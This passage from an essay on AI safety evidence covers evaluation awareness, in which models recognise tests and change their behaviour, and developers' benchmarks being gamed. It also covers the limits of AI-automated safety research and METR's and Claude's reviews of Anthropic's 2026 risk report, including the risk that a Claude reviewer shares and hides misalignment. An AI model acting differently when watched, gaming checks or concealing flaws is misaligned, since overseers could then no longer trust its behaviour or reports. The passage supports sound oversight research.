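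More capable models may also recognize when they are being tested. According to cheema's post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic found signs of this in 43 percent of automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 percent for the earlier Opus 5. In these transcripts, a judge model found internal evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. Without one, a reader can't tell whether the model would behave better or worse outside the test, or by how much.

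In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a related concern about developers' alignment benchmarks in general. She writes that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to game the benchmark. No settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, so someone who understands how the model got a good score has to interpret that score.

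### Automation collapse

Chen and colleagues let agents invent methods but leave the choice of tests to people. Automation collapse is an argument about how much human work this division can save. It compares three ways to develop a method for making AI systems safe. People can write the method themselves. They can let an AI system write it and check the result only with experiments that people designed. Or they can let an AI system write it and also check the system's scientific reasoning, including any experiments it invented.

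In the second arrangement, nobody relies on the AI system's reasoning, so all the confidence has to come from the experiments. Someone must then explain why a method that passes them will be safe, even though an AI system searched through many candidates for one that would pass. The explanation has to cover the agents, the search and the tests together, because they form one large procedure that people have designed. That procedure needs as good a justification as a method that people wrote by hand, so in this sense the second arrangement reduces to the first.

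Automation can still make the work much faster, and modest claims may need only a short justification. For example, the hidden benchmark is probably good enough evidence that one of Chen and colleagues' methods makes a small model more resistant to jailbreaks. A claim that the next generation of models won't scheme would need a much longer justification, and running more automated experiments wouldn't provide it.

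Anyone who can write such a justification should also ask whether it would support a simpler arrangement. For example, people could train a model only to rewrite situations until a suspect model misbehaves, instead of letting an agent design its own traps for the suspect model. The simpler arrangement would be easier to analyse because people would have fixed more of its structure.

The third arrangement avoids the collapse, but people then have to judge the AI system's reasoning, a task Bowkis and colleagues think people do badly. Suppose an agent cites a model's misbehaviour on an innocent-looking prompt as evidence that the model is misaligned. The agent may have tried thousands of rewordings to find that prompt. The misbehaviour is real, but it may reveal little about what the model would do in ordinary use, and a reviewer who doesn't know about the search would give it too much weight.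 The argument's proponents therefore want people to decide in advance what standard of evidence to use and who will apply it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside reviewers have examined a real safety argument of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Others concern safeguards that would limit the harm and whether Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong.

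Anthropic rated the risk low, up from very low in February. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Anthropic chose the higher rating to reflect uncertainty after recent incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The rating was therefore a judgement about the argument as a whole and did not simply follow from the eight claims.

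In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" because it rests entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and its feedback changed none of the conclusions.

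Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Limited capability is a sensible reason to accept the conclusion for these models, but it gets weaker with each more capable model. A developer who wanted to reuse the argument a year later would need to replace that reason with better evidence about safeguards or alignment.

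The reviewers were much more critical of the evidence. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Evidence from such methods carries little weight by Bloomfield and Rushby's measure. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, the reviewers also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

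METR had much better access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The two reviews cover different sections, so we can't tell from them how much the additional access mattered.

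These reviews can also change the argument. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in the year, Anthropic sent a revised version, and METR (2026) published separate reviews of the original and the revision. Readers can see which version each review covers, which matters if a developer later cites one as support.

Claude reviewed the August report too. According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything. The review took 24 minutes. The model first noted the obvious conflict of interest, then called the section candid and largely faithful. But it called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports", and objected that Anthropic had entirely redacted one of the incidents most informative about alignment. Anthropic called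 the criticisms fair.

This review was useful because Claude could search records that METR's October reviewers did not have, and a person can check specific criticisms like these against the same records. Its general approval is weaker evidence than its specific criticisms because a Claude model was judging an assessment of Claude models. If they share a form of misalignment, the reviewer might not recognize it or might not report it.

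The report's section on biological weapons also relies on Claude for evidence. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against biological misuse had not run on about 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 screen what the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Nobody could have read 133 million exchanges, so it was reasonable to screen them with a model. But reading the flagged transcripts can only show which flags were false alarms. To estimate how much misuse Sonnet 5 missed, people would have to read a sample of the transcripts it passed, or plant some harmful ones and count how many it flags.
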